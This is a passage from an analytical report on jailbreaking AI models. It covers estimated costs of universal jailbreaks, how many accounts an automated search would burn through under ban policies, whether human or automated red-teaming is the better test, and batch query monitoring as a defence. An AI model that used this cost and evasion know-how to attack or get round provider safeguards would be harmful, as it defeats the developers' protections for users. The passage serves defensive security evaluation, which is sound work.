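| Timm and colleagues, random combinations | Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Timm and colleagues, random combinations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000 to find with the same tools. It stresses that all its prices assume an attacker who already has those tools.

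The institute's prices also leave out most of F, the set-up cost. Davies and colleagues spent months developing their method, and they used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. Suppose that a provider flagged a tenth of the 660,000 queries and closed each account after 20 flags. The search would use up 3,300 accounts. At $20 each, they would cost $66,000, or 200 times the price of the queries. An attacker who reuses a published method avoids some of the development work but still needs the accounts. So $200 is a realistic price for running a search in 2026, but it does not yet cover everything an outsider needs to attack a well-defended model.

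### Which attacker should a developer test against?

One position is that human-style attacks remain the right test. Nasr and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular system. They recommend that companies keep using human testers and tell those testers how the defences work. The contest results support this position, and so does the record of misuse, where attackers have mostly relied on plausible stories. A developer with a limited budget would learn more about Grok 4.5 from one experienced tester than from a program that combines techniques at random.

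The opposing view is that cheap automated search has made worst-case testing more relevant than it was before 2022. *Claudini* argues that a defence should at least withstand attacks designed by AI agents before anyone believes it is robust. Davies and colleagues warn that weak automated attacks can give defenders false confidence, and their results show that extensive human testing can do the same. Thousands of hours of public testing had produced one universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers, which might have suggested that others would be very hard to find.

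The second position is stronger than it was for spam filters, because optimized attacks no longer require rare skills and a large budget. But it supports some worst-case tests much better than others. If a company uses a published model as its filter, an attacker can download the same weights, so the company should test the filter with gradient-based attacks. For a closed model, recent evidence points to searches that use queries and another language model, and gives little reason to expect suffixes computed on other models to work.

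A realistic test of a closed model should also let the provider close accounts. An automated search may trigger thousands of flags before it succeeds, which gives the provider a chance to stop it even if no single query looks like conclusive evidence of an attack. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring queries in batches as well as one at a time. An expert who needs only a few attempts to find a convincing pretext gives the provider far fewer queries to monitor.
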